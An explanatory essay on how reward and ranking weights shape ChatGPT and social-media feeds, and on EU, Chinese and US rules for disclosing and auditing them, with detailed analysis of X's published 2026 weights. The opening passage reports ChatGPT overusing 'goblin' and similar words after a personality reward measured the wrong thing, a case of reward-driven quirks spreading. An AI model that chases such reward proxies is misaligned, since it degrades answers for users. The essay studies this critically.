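The reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which led the model to mention goblins, also measured the wrong thing. The instructions for that personality asked for "playful use of language". A goblin metaphor is an easy way to sound playful, and the word can appear in answers on almost any subject.

OpenAI applied this reward only when it trained the model with the Nerdy instructions, so the reward's weight was zero for all other answers. Yet mentions of goblins and gremlins increased over the same period by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

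OpenAI first counted such words partly by luck. Users had complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar in tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the colleagues checking the complaints to include both words. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, and OpenAI connected it to the reward only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

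OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. On further investigation, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

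## Laws on disclosing and auditing objectives, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward because it had the rewards, the training examples and the model's answers. Outsiders rarely have any of these. Since 2022 several governments have required companies to describe what their algorithms optimize for. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules for feeds. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

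### What platforms must tell their users

Article 27 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires platforms to set out in plain language the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".

That wording doesn't require platforms to disclose the weights themselves. A platform could write that comments count for more than likes because they take more effort, without saying whether a comment is worth two likes or thirty. The law firm Freshfields also notes that platforms don't have to provide information on every parameter. Verfassungsblog (2023) warned that the value of Article 27 would depend on how people interpreted it.

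Meta publishes a long, undated page about how it ranks posts from friends, groups and pages in Facebook's Feed. The ranking uses more than 100 prediction models, which the page describes in about three dozen lines. The page sorts the predictions into three groups by how well they show whether a post will be valuable, and Meta tends to use the 14 in the top group most often. The page lists the predictions in each group alphabetically and doesn't give their weights.

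The list shows that Meta now uses the predicted chance of an angry reaction to push a post down. The weight on angry reactions, which began at five times that of a like and fell to zero in 2020, is therefore now negative. The top group includes a downstream prediction, the number of extra comments a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it. Facebook cut back its use of such predictions for politics and health in 2020. The predicted answer to the "worth your time" survey is in the second group, and the predicted chance that the viewer will report the post is in the third, although a signal that Meta seldom uses could still have a large weight when it does.

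Nobody could rank two posts with this page, and it would read the same if Meta doubled the weight on comments.

Meta says the relative impact of each prediction depends on the person and the post. That is a valid reason not to publish one number as if it applied to everybody, but Meta could still publish an average and a range.

Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, which the company updated in March 2025, describes a smaller system in more detail. A light model picks about 1,000 videos, and the system then calculates a relevance score for the top 200. Meta names ten predictions and the data behind each. For example, the system estimates the chance that someone will watch for more than 30 seconds partly from how often they have watched videos of similar length for that long. Clicking "Show less" temporarily lowers the score of similar videos, but Meta doesn't say by how much or for how long.

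### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, and Article 27(3) requires them to make the choice between feeds directly and easily accessible. In the most important case so far, the Dutch civil rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleged that Facebook and Instagram hid the option, removed functions from people who chose it, and switched them back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app.

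On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember each user's choice and make the option easy to find. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users didn't get them until at least mid-March. In March an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken procedural questions to the Dutch Supreme Court.

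The ruling covers only the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only there, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. It opened two investigations into Meta on 5 May 2026 (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Meta told the Irish Examiner that it had not broken the law and that it had announced a feed without profiling in 2023 (*Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*).

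These cases let people opt out of a personalised formula, but they don't change its weights. A feed without profiling can still weight posts, for instance by how recent or popular they are. Fabbri also asks whether many people will use the option once they can find it.

### Assessing risks and reducing them

Articles 34 and 35 affect the weights more directly. Every very large platform must assess how its recommender system contributes to "systemic risks", including risks to mental health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. TikTok's 2025 report is long but does not disclose the settings that matter.

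TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past interests can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm them even if every video follows the rules. Its main remedy is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a run of similar videos on sensitive subjects. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's report doesn't state how much repetition the company tolerates. TikTok wrote only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

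TikTok rated "Online Engagement Risks" as one broad category, which also covers dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. The rating was medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after. Isola objects that TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so the removal figures can't show whether it works. Isola adds that TikTok measured how many people adopted its user controls rather than how the controls affected the feed.

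A useful test would compare people who have the safeguard with people who don't, and count the runs of similar videos in each group. TikTok did have such a comparison. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. This doesn't prove that the changes would have saved him, but 10% is a very large group to leave without a safeguard against serious harm, and a smaller or shorter test might have given TikTok the answer it needed.

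### The first finding about a signal

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken both articles. Its main complaint about the feed is a claim about an exchange rate. According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission thinks TikTok puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something. It wants the company to:

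- rely more on what users explicitly ask for
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

Suppose someone who often lingers on weight-loss videos presses "not interested" on one. The system predicts that this person will watch another weight-loss video for 40 seconds and a cooking video for 15. If each predicted second adds 0.01 to a video's score, the two videos score 0.40 and 0.15. If pressing the button subtracts 0.20 from the scores of similar videos, the weight-loss video still ranks first, with 0.20 against 0.15. Raising the button's penalty above 0.25 would put the cooking video first, and so would cutting the weight on viewing time to zero.

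The Commission has asked for both kinds of change, and the second is drastic. Expected playtime was one of the four terms in TikTok's leaked formula. Without viewing time, TikTok would know much less about people who watch a lot but rarely press anything. Likes are also ambiguous. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) notes that some people like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, without wanting to see more of it themselves.

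It is also unclear what removing a signal would mean. TikTok could delete the playtime term from the formula and still use past viewing time to predict likes. Meta's Feed page lists viewing time both as something Feed predicts and as an input to its predictions. Banning viewing time only from the formula might change little.

The Commission's evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because officials have kept their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Martin reports that officials told reporters they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the team "didn't really need access to the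 exact algorithm". That is reasonable for showing that the feed repeats harmful subjects, but showing that viewing time causes the repetition takes more evidence, such as an experiment with the viewing-time weight set to zero.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. The case against TikTok has been open since 19 February 2024.

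### Findings about ranking and findings about other things

Officials said the November finding was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Two earlier findings in 2026 had covered recommenders as one part of "addictive design", along with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. TikTok called the first "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In the second, the Commission told Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*).

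Most of the other cases did not concern weights. The October 2025 findings that RTÉ covered were about transparency rules, including researchers' access to public data. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) was about children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers.

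| Date | Company | Subject | Type of decision | About ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Transparency rules | Preliminary finding | No |
| December 2025 | X | Blue ticks, advertising archive, data access | Fine | No |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding | Partly |
| 29 April 2026 | Meta | Children under 13 | Preliminary finding | No |
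| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding | Partly |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | Preliminary finding | No |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated harmful recommendations | Preliminary finding | Yes |

None of the ranking cases in the table had led to a fine. In January 2026 the Commission extended an older investigation of X to cover X's new recommender, which uses its Grok language model. If the officials' description of the TikTok case is right, the X investigation had produced no finding about ranking by early November. A separate investigation of repeated recommendations on Facebook and Instagram was also still open.

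Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the addictive design cases may not survive in court. An authority can punish a company only under a rule that makes clear what the company had to do, and Articles 34 and 35 don't mention autoplay, endless scrolling or optimising for engagement. The Commission could have published guidelines on these risks first, after a public consultation, but the article suggests that the Commission prefers to use preliminary findings as an opening offer in a negotiation. The decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, so a similar delay would put a decision on Meta's or TikTok's design in 2027 or later.

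This objection is strong against the demand for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. Meta could cut the weight on comments by 1% and claim to have complied, and the Commission has set no measure that would show otherwise. The objection is weaker where children are concerned. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on protecting minors, which include adapting recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Companies therefore had some warning, though not of a ban on one particular signal.

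The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would turn parts of those guidelines into binding rules. Officials told Martin that one provision, inspired by the TikTok case, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. This could be very easy to satisfy, because a formula that gave predicted survey answers a thousandth of the influence of viewing time would no longer rely solely on engagement. A rule about effective weights, or about how often children get repeated videos on harmful subjects, would be much harder to evade.

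### Audits, explanations and data

The DSA also requires companies to undergo a yearly third-party audit and give regulators and vetted researchers access to data, as Freshfields notes. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, and can therefore accept a list of main parameters as complete without judging their weights, such as whether a comment should count as much as thirty likes.

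Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems when regulators ask. A regulator could use this power to obtain the weights, the success metric and the A/B tests that led managers to choose them. It could then check whether a company had seen a harm in its own experiments and launched the change anyway. Leaked documents allowed journalists to make the same check on Facebook.

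Researchers have a narrower right, limited to studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it could readily object to sharing weights on those grounds. Data on what users were shown may be easier to get, and would let academics audit more than what volunteers see on their screens.

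### China's filings and American state laws

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They require companies to tell the public the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file its algorithm type and a self-assessment with the authorities within ten working days of starting. The rules also limit the objectives companies can choose, by forbidding models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

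In 2025 Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, publicly explained how it ranks videos. It multiplies the predicted probability of each user action by a value weight for that action to set each video's priority. TikTok's leaked formula has almost the same structure, and in both cases the public didn't learn the value weights. The Chinese government may know more from the filings, but it also controls what Douyin may show, so this is a poor model of independent oversight.

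American states have mostly regulated who may receive a personalised feed. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict these feeds for minors who lack a parent's consent, but companies can comply without disclosing their algorithms' weights.

Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, also from 2024, comes closer to requiring platforms to disclose their weights. A platform must explain how it assesses users' views of the quality of content, and how it weights those assessments against the other signals in its ranking. For example, it would have to explain how it weights a predicted "worth your time" answer against a predicted comment, but not how it weights a comment against a like. The law doesn't clearly require a number, so a company might answer that it gives quality "significant" weight.

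### What AI developers must write down

The EU's AI Act sets a comparable duty for language models. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, including "what the model is designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025.

For a model trained on mixed rewards, a full answer would list each reward, its weight and any condition attached to it, such as giving the point for length only to correct answers. But a developer could instead write that the model aims to be helpful, honest and safe. "Parameters" is ambiguous too, because in machine learning it usually means the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts, not the few weights people choose.

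Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities when asked, but officials have to keep it confidential, so the public can't read it. Companies that build products on a model receive a different document, which the Act doesn't require to include the statement about optimisation. Under these rules, OpenAI could have told the AI Office about its thumbs-up reward in April 2025 without telling ChatGPT users.

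Outside assessors have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI since late 2026, under agreements with the companies. To audit a model's reward, they would need more than general access to the model: the weights, the spread of each signal during training and, ideally, a run with one reward removed. Annex XI gives them no right to any of this, so they can examine reward design only to the extent that each company agrees.

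### Should companies have to publish their weights?

Facebook's history is a good argument for publishing weights. Staff questioned the fivefold weight on emoji reactions in 2017, and Facebook took about three years to correct it for anger. If outsiders had known the number, public criticism might have led Facebook to correct it sooner, since its staff did consider which values they could defend in public.

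Companies say that people would exploit the weights if they were published. Meta gives less information about the signals it uses to find problematic posts, to guard against abuse. This argument is convincing for a spam detector, because a spammer who knows what triggers it can avoid those triggers, but less convincing for how much a comment counts relative to a like. BuzzFeed and the European parties had worked out what Facebook rewarded without seeing the weights, and large publishers can afford to run such experiments constantly, so secrecy mainly disadvantages small publishers and ordinary users. Publication would still do some harm, because more people would beg for comments if they knew a comment was worth thirty likes, and companies would have to rely more on actions that are hard to fake.

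Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosure for feeds than for language models. TikTok's leaked formula was conventional, and a rival with different users would need different weights. For a language model, a well-designed mix of rewards may have taken many expensive training runs to find. Trade secrecy does not justify hiding the weights from a regulator that has to keep them confidential in either case. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) stresses this "vertical" transparency and the role of oversight bodies in making the DSA's rules effective.

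Weights differ between users and change over time, sometimes every week, so a number in the terms and conditions would soon be out of date. But companies already need a record of which weights were live during each experiment to interpret the results. Facebook set its points for half a year at a time and wrote notes explaining them. A platform could give regulators the full dated record and publish a summary every few months, with the average exchange rates and how much they vary between users.

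A table of weights alone would also mislead people, as Twitter's did. The summary would have to include effective weights and any multipliers that the system applies after adding up the weighted terms. It should also name the success metric, which Article 27 doesn't clearly require platforms to disclose.

Voluntary publication is an unreliable substitute for legally required disclosure. The code X released in January 2026 did not appear to include the weights, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. No law required X to include them.

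## X's published weights and their revisions in 2026

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026 and has revised them several times since. On 10 January, Elon Musk had promised to release within seven days all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) puts the first release on 20 January, three days late. The next major release came 16 weeks later, in mid-May.

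Musk had made a similar pledge in 2023. Twitter changed that year's table of weights within days, and a newer version of the code appeared in 2025, but with every engagement weight set to zero. Social Media Today was therefore a little unfair when it wrote in January that X had never updated the 2023 code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had warned that a table of weights stays useful only if the company keeps it up to date.

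### Code without numbers

The new system, called Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X's engineers adapted it from Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. Phoenix predicts what a user will do with a post, mostly from that user's past actions. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a commentary on the May release, quotes X's engineers as having "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature here is an input to the predictions. People still set the weights that combine the predictions into a score, and the May code included the formula but not the weights' values.

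Users drew advice from the code about how to raise a post's reach. Dataconomy quotes the researcher John Thickstun on their theories: "They can’t possibly draw those conclusions from what was released." One of the few usable details was that the system dropped posts more than a day old. Leibniz-HBI also doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, because it was unclear what role Grok played in choosing posts.

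The May release included a small demonstration model that outsiders could run. In YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, a user named Jason Zhu describes running it on 537,000 sports posts and comparing its ranking with a real For You feed. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was −0.10. If no posts tied, the two rankings agreed on the order of 45% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

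The test shows that nobody could reproduce the feed from what X had released by May, but it doesn't prove that X's real system differs from its published code. Zhu's formula gave a like twice the weight of a reply, while the working table in August gave a reply ten times the weight of a like. The demonstration model also predicted almost no likes, replies or reposts, so the order of posts depended mainly on predicted viewing time.

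### The August table

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" at what the August release contained. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes the interview and reports that the public code had grown 10 to 15 times larger. It now included the filters, the weights and the code for training Phoenix. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the release, reproduced the full list of weights. These are the main entries.

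| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing through X's own menu | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Opening a photograph or video | 0.05 |
| Viewing the post, for each second | 0.004 |
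| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Likes and reposts have the same weights as in Twitter's 2023 table, while a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5.

According to a comment above the weights in the code, they reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Readers cannot separate these two factors from the table alone. For example, muting has nearly twice the weight of blocking, although blocking is more drastic. X may consider a mute a better sign of a bad recommendation, or people may mute less often.

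The smallest weight, on viewing time, may be one of the most influential. If a viewer spends ten seconds longer on one post than on another, the first post's score gains an extra 0.04, as much as it would from an increase of eight percentage points in the chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, similarly calculates that 125 seconds equal one certain like, but warns that the weight's real influence depends on how the model scales its predictions.

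### One report and 468 likes

Within a day, people had divided 234 by 0.5 and were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. "One report can destroy your entire post," Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, a thread posted on the day of the release. Readers had made the same mistake with the 2023 table. This time X responded by adding an explanation to the code on 14 August. Antipov (2026) summarises the explanation in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

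As in 2023, the weights multiply predictions of how one viewer will respond to a post, not the number of likes and reports it already has. X added that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would barely affect the score.

That figure allows a better estimate of how much reports count. If a report were exactly a thousand times less likely than a like, reports would take 234 / 1,000 = 0.234 points away from an average post for every 0.5 points that likes add, or 47% as much. X says the gap is wider, so the true share is lower. To give the two actions equal influence on the average post, as Twitter's engineers once did, X would have to give a report a weight more negative than −500.

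But averages don't show the cases in which the report weight matters. For example, X could show a hypothetical post about immigration to two viewers, one who usually agrees with the author and one who often reports similar posts.

| Prediction | First viewer | Points | Second viewer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 6% | +0.030 | 1% | +0.005 |
| Reply | 0.5% | +0.025 | 1% | +0.050 |
| Not interested | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
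| Report | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | +0.029 | | −0.192 |

The same post, with the same history, does fairly well with the first viewer and badly with the second. If a third person now reports it, neither total changes directly. The model may later learn from the report, but according to X's comments this mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reported it.

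X also says that a negative action counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together should therefore have little effect on the post's score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly does not call such campaigns harmless, because reports may also reach X's moderation and safety systems, which work outside this formula.

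### What X does after adding up the points

The weighted sum goes through five more steps before X has a final order.

1. If the total is negative, X squeezes it into a narrow band just above zero. Bad posts keep their order but rank below every post with a positive total.
2. X can lift one post by a little-known author to around the 15th or 16th place. The author must have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views.
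3. X reduces an author's second and later posts as it did in 2023, to no less than 25% of their score.
4. As in 2023, posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
5. Among roughly the top 150 posts, X chooses a set that balances high scores against similarity, then puts the chosen posts back in order of score.

Because the first step moves every score above zero, the discount on posts by strangers always lowers their scores. Without that step, multiplying a score of −0.20 by 0.75 would raise it to −0.15, and the discount would help bad posts by strangers.

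The third step uses the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already in the list. If a stranger's third post has a sum of 0.40, its final score is 0.40 × 0.4375 × 0.75 ≈ 0.13. According to the agency's guide, the reduction applies only when the posts compete in the same batch, so an author who spreads them over the day may never be affected.

A separate set of filters can then remove a post whatever its score. X selects 50 posts to show 35 because it expects the filters to remove some. If the viewer follows the author, X skips 26 of the checks. A filter that wrongly marks a post as spam can therefore hide it from strangers while followers still see it. The author would suddenly lose new readers, and no change in the weights would explain the loss. After the filters, X may reorder posts again so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones.

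### The bonus for mutual followers

X had made one of its most important changes to the reply weight a month before the table appeared. In July Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced that X would show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", accounts that follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bier as saying that X had noticed information about mutuals was missing from the algorithm, so friends appeared less often among the replies, and the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". He hoped the change would also help groups form around shared interests.

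Hutchinson found it odd that a social network needed to add this at all. The May release suggests that the need could arise when engineers remove hand-made inputs and leave a model to learn from behaviour, because they can also remove a fact everyone had taken for granted.

In the August code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other, but only for original posts. This makes the weight four times the usual one, much less than the fifteenfold increase Bier later described. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) described the change as a boost for replies in a friend's comment section. Bier wanted that result, but the bonus in the code affects which posts enter the feed. Friends who see a post can then reply to it.

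The table scores three invented posts on likes and replies alone.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score without the bonus | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photograph | 10% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Friend's angry post | 4% | 5% | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| Stranger's angry post | 4% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without the bonus, the stranger's angry post ranks above the friend's photograph. With it, the photograph moves ahead, which fits Bier's claim that the change reduced ragebait. But the friend's angry post gains most, because the bonus multiplies the chance of a reply regardless of the reply's likely content. X's bonus applies only to replies, whereas Facebook's multiplier for close relationships applied to the whole score, so a friend's photograph could also gain from its likes.

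The change reportedly led people to write more original posts and spend slightly less time on X. If so, the company deliberately traded one thing it wants for another, and the sizes of the two effects would show how much lost time its managers accepted for each additional post. More posts from ordinary users can also increase time spent later, so the early loss may be temporary. X could test this by comparing users who got the change with a holdout group who didn't.

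### Four increases in one penalty

X has changed the "not interested" weight at least four times since August. The figures below come from a commentator who compares each release with the previous one, and anyone can check them against the repository's history on GitHub.

| Release in 2026 | Not interested | Change | Like | Ratio to a like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | | 0.5 | 86.4 |
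| Late September | −47.52 | +10% | | |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | +10% | | |
| Early November | −53.07 | +1.5% | 0.708 | 75.0 |
| Early December | −55.72 | +5% | 0.708 | 78.7 |

The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% in less than four months, but the weight of a like grew by 42%, so the penalty shrank relative to the weight of a like. In August, one percentage point in the chance of "not interested" cancelled 86.4 points in the chance of a like, and in December it cancelled 78.7.

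The penalty for "not interested" grew relative to the weight of a reply between August and December. The reply weight appears to have stayed at 5, since a reply between mutual followers still counted 20 in December. On that basis, one percentage point of "not interested" probability cancelled 8.6 percentage points of reply probability in August and 11.1 in December. Two posts with the same 0.1% chance of "not interested" can move in opposite directions.

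| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score in August | Score in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular joke | 8% | 0.5% | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Argument | 1% | 2% | 0.062 | 0.051 |

The argument still ranks first, but its lead has fallen from 0.040 to 0.025. This may be the most important effect of the revisions, and anyone who read only the headline number would miss it. The mute, block and report weights stayed the same, so the mistaken arithmetic that made a report worth 468 likes now makes it worth 330.

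The code does not include the reasons for the increases. The two rises of exactly 10% look as if someone raised the weight by hand, checked the results and raised it again. If X had recalculated the weight from how often people choose "not interested", the percentages would probably be less round. The like weight of 0.708 is not a round number, though, and may come from an automatic search or from rescaling after the model changed. If a retrained model predicts fewer likes for every post, a higher weight on likes could simply restore their old influence.

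So the revisions prove that the relative weights in the formula changed, but not that X changed how much it values a like. Determining that would require the average predictions before and after each release, which would show whether the effective weights also changed.

### The turn to reading time

In October Musk announced that X was developing recommendation models that better predict how long someone will view a post, and that it wanted to identify posts people read from beginning to end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X hadn't explained the rollout or how much weight the new predictions would get relative to existing signals.

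Viewing time was already in the August formula. Better predictions of it can change the feed a great deal while its weight stays at 0.004 per second, and a comparison of two tables of weights would not show the change. If the old model predicted about eight seconds for nearly every post, viewing time hardly affected the order. If a new model correctly predicts 3 seconds for one post and 40 for another, the same weight separates them by 0.148 points, as much as a difference of 30 percentage points in the chance of a like.

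The two measures Musk described favour different posts. A two-line joke takes 4 seconds and nearly everyone finishes it, while an essay might take an average of 60 seconds with only a fifth of readers reaching the end. If 95% finish the joke and w is the weight on finishing, the scores from reading alone are

joke: 0.004 × 4 + 0.95w, essay: 0.004 × 60 + 0.20w

The essay and the joke tie when w is about 0.30. Below that the essay wins, and above it the joke does. X would be choosing between long and short posts when it set w, whether or not anyone at the company thought of it that way. YouTube's video makers responded to watch time in 2012 by both shortening and lengthening their videos, and writers on X can likewise shorten or lengthen their posts.

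Time spent reading has a clear advantage over replies as a signal, because people can show interest without joining an argument. But people also read things that upset them, and may read them to the end. Musk's plan gives reading time more importance on X, while the European Commission told TikTok to stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal less than three weeks after his announcement. The rising penalty for "not interested" could partly compensate if people use the button on posts they regret reading.

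A new signal may also be in the formula for some time before it has any effect. The December code reportedly includes a prediction of whether someone will finish a video longer than 30 seconds, but gives it a weight of zero.

### What published code can establish

The releases let outsiders date a revision to within a few weeks, whereas Facebook's weights became public only years later, through a leak. Outsiders can also check popular claims against the formula and see rules that X has built but not switched on. One such rule in the December code would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post attracted unusually many reposts per like.

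Coleman said that people outside the company could also run some of the systems, including the ranker. Anyone can therefore test the formula itself by feeding in the same predictions, changing the reply weight from 5 to 20 and seeing which posts move. But *What's missing*, a list of what the August release withholds, includes Phoenix's trained parameters, so outsiders can't reproduce the predictions X uses. Antipov reports that X supplied synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments. Training Phoenix on invented users will show an outsider how the software works, but not what X recommends to real users.

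The list also includes the instructions given to the AI system that labels posts, some of the rule files, the advertising auction and the method for assembling each user's history. X replaced several cutoffs with 9.99, so a reader can see that a limit exists but not how strict it is. In January Musk had promised to publish all the code used to recommend posts and advertisements.

A switch that X has not published can determine whether a published weight applies. The December code checks for labels on posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies then add nothing to the post's score. For a post by a mutual follower, that would lower the reply weight from 20 to 0. Outsiders can see the rule in the public code but not its final switch, so they can't be certain that X is applying it.

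Several Slashdot readers asked how anyone could know that X runs the code it publishes, and one expected the software to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull. The design gives that worry some basis. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a walkthrough of the May release, describes the weights as settings that engineers can change while the system is running, without installing new code, so X could publish accurate weights and change them the next day. Antipov adds that some settings for little-known authors depend on which experimental group a user belongs to, so a single table may not apply to every user even on the day X publishes it.

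People can test some published rules by watching their own feeds. For example, X stores a user's scored posts for three minutes, so a feed refreshed within that time should often draw on the same posts. Volunteers could check this in an afternoon, but they can't isolate the reply weight in the same way.

X also has a tool, Under the Hood, that lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file of the labels X has applied to their account and posts. They can't get this information from the code, and it might explain a sudden loss of readers. However, the file contains monthly totals, so it doesn't show how many places a particular post lost in the ranking.

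Coleman invited outsiders to submit improvements to the code for X's engineers to consider. Someone could propose, for example, a smaller reply bonus for posts likely to start an argument. Only X could A/B test the change, and it would judge the result by its own success metric.

Musk has proposed the most direct answer to these doubts. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that on 15 July he promised to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matches it. Reviewers could do much of this without seeing Phoenix's trained parameters. X would record the predictions, the settings in force and the final order for a random sample of real visits, and the reviewers would recalculate the scores from the published weights. They would have to choose the sample themselves and repeat the check without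 notice, because settings can be changed in seconds and might otherwise match the published ones only on the day of the review.
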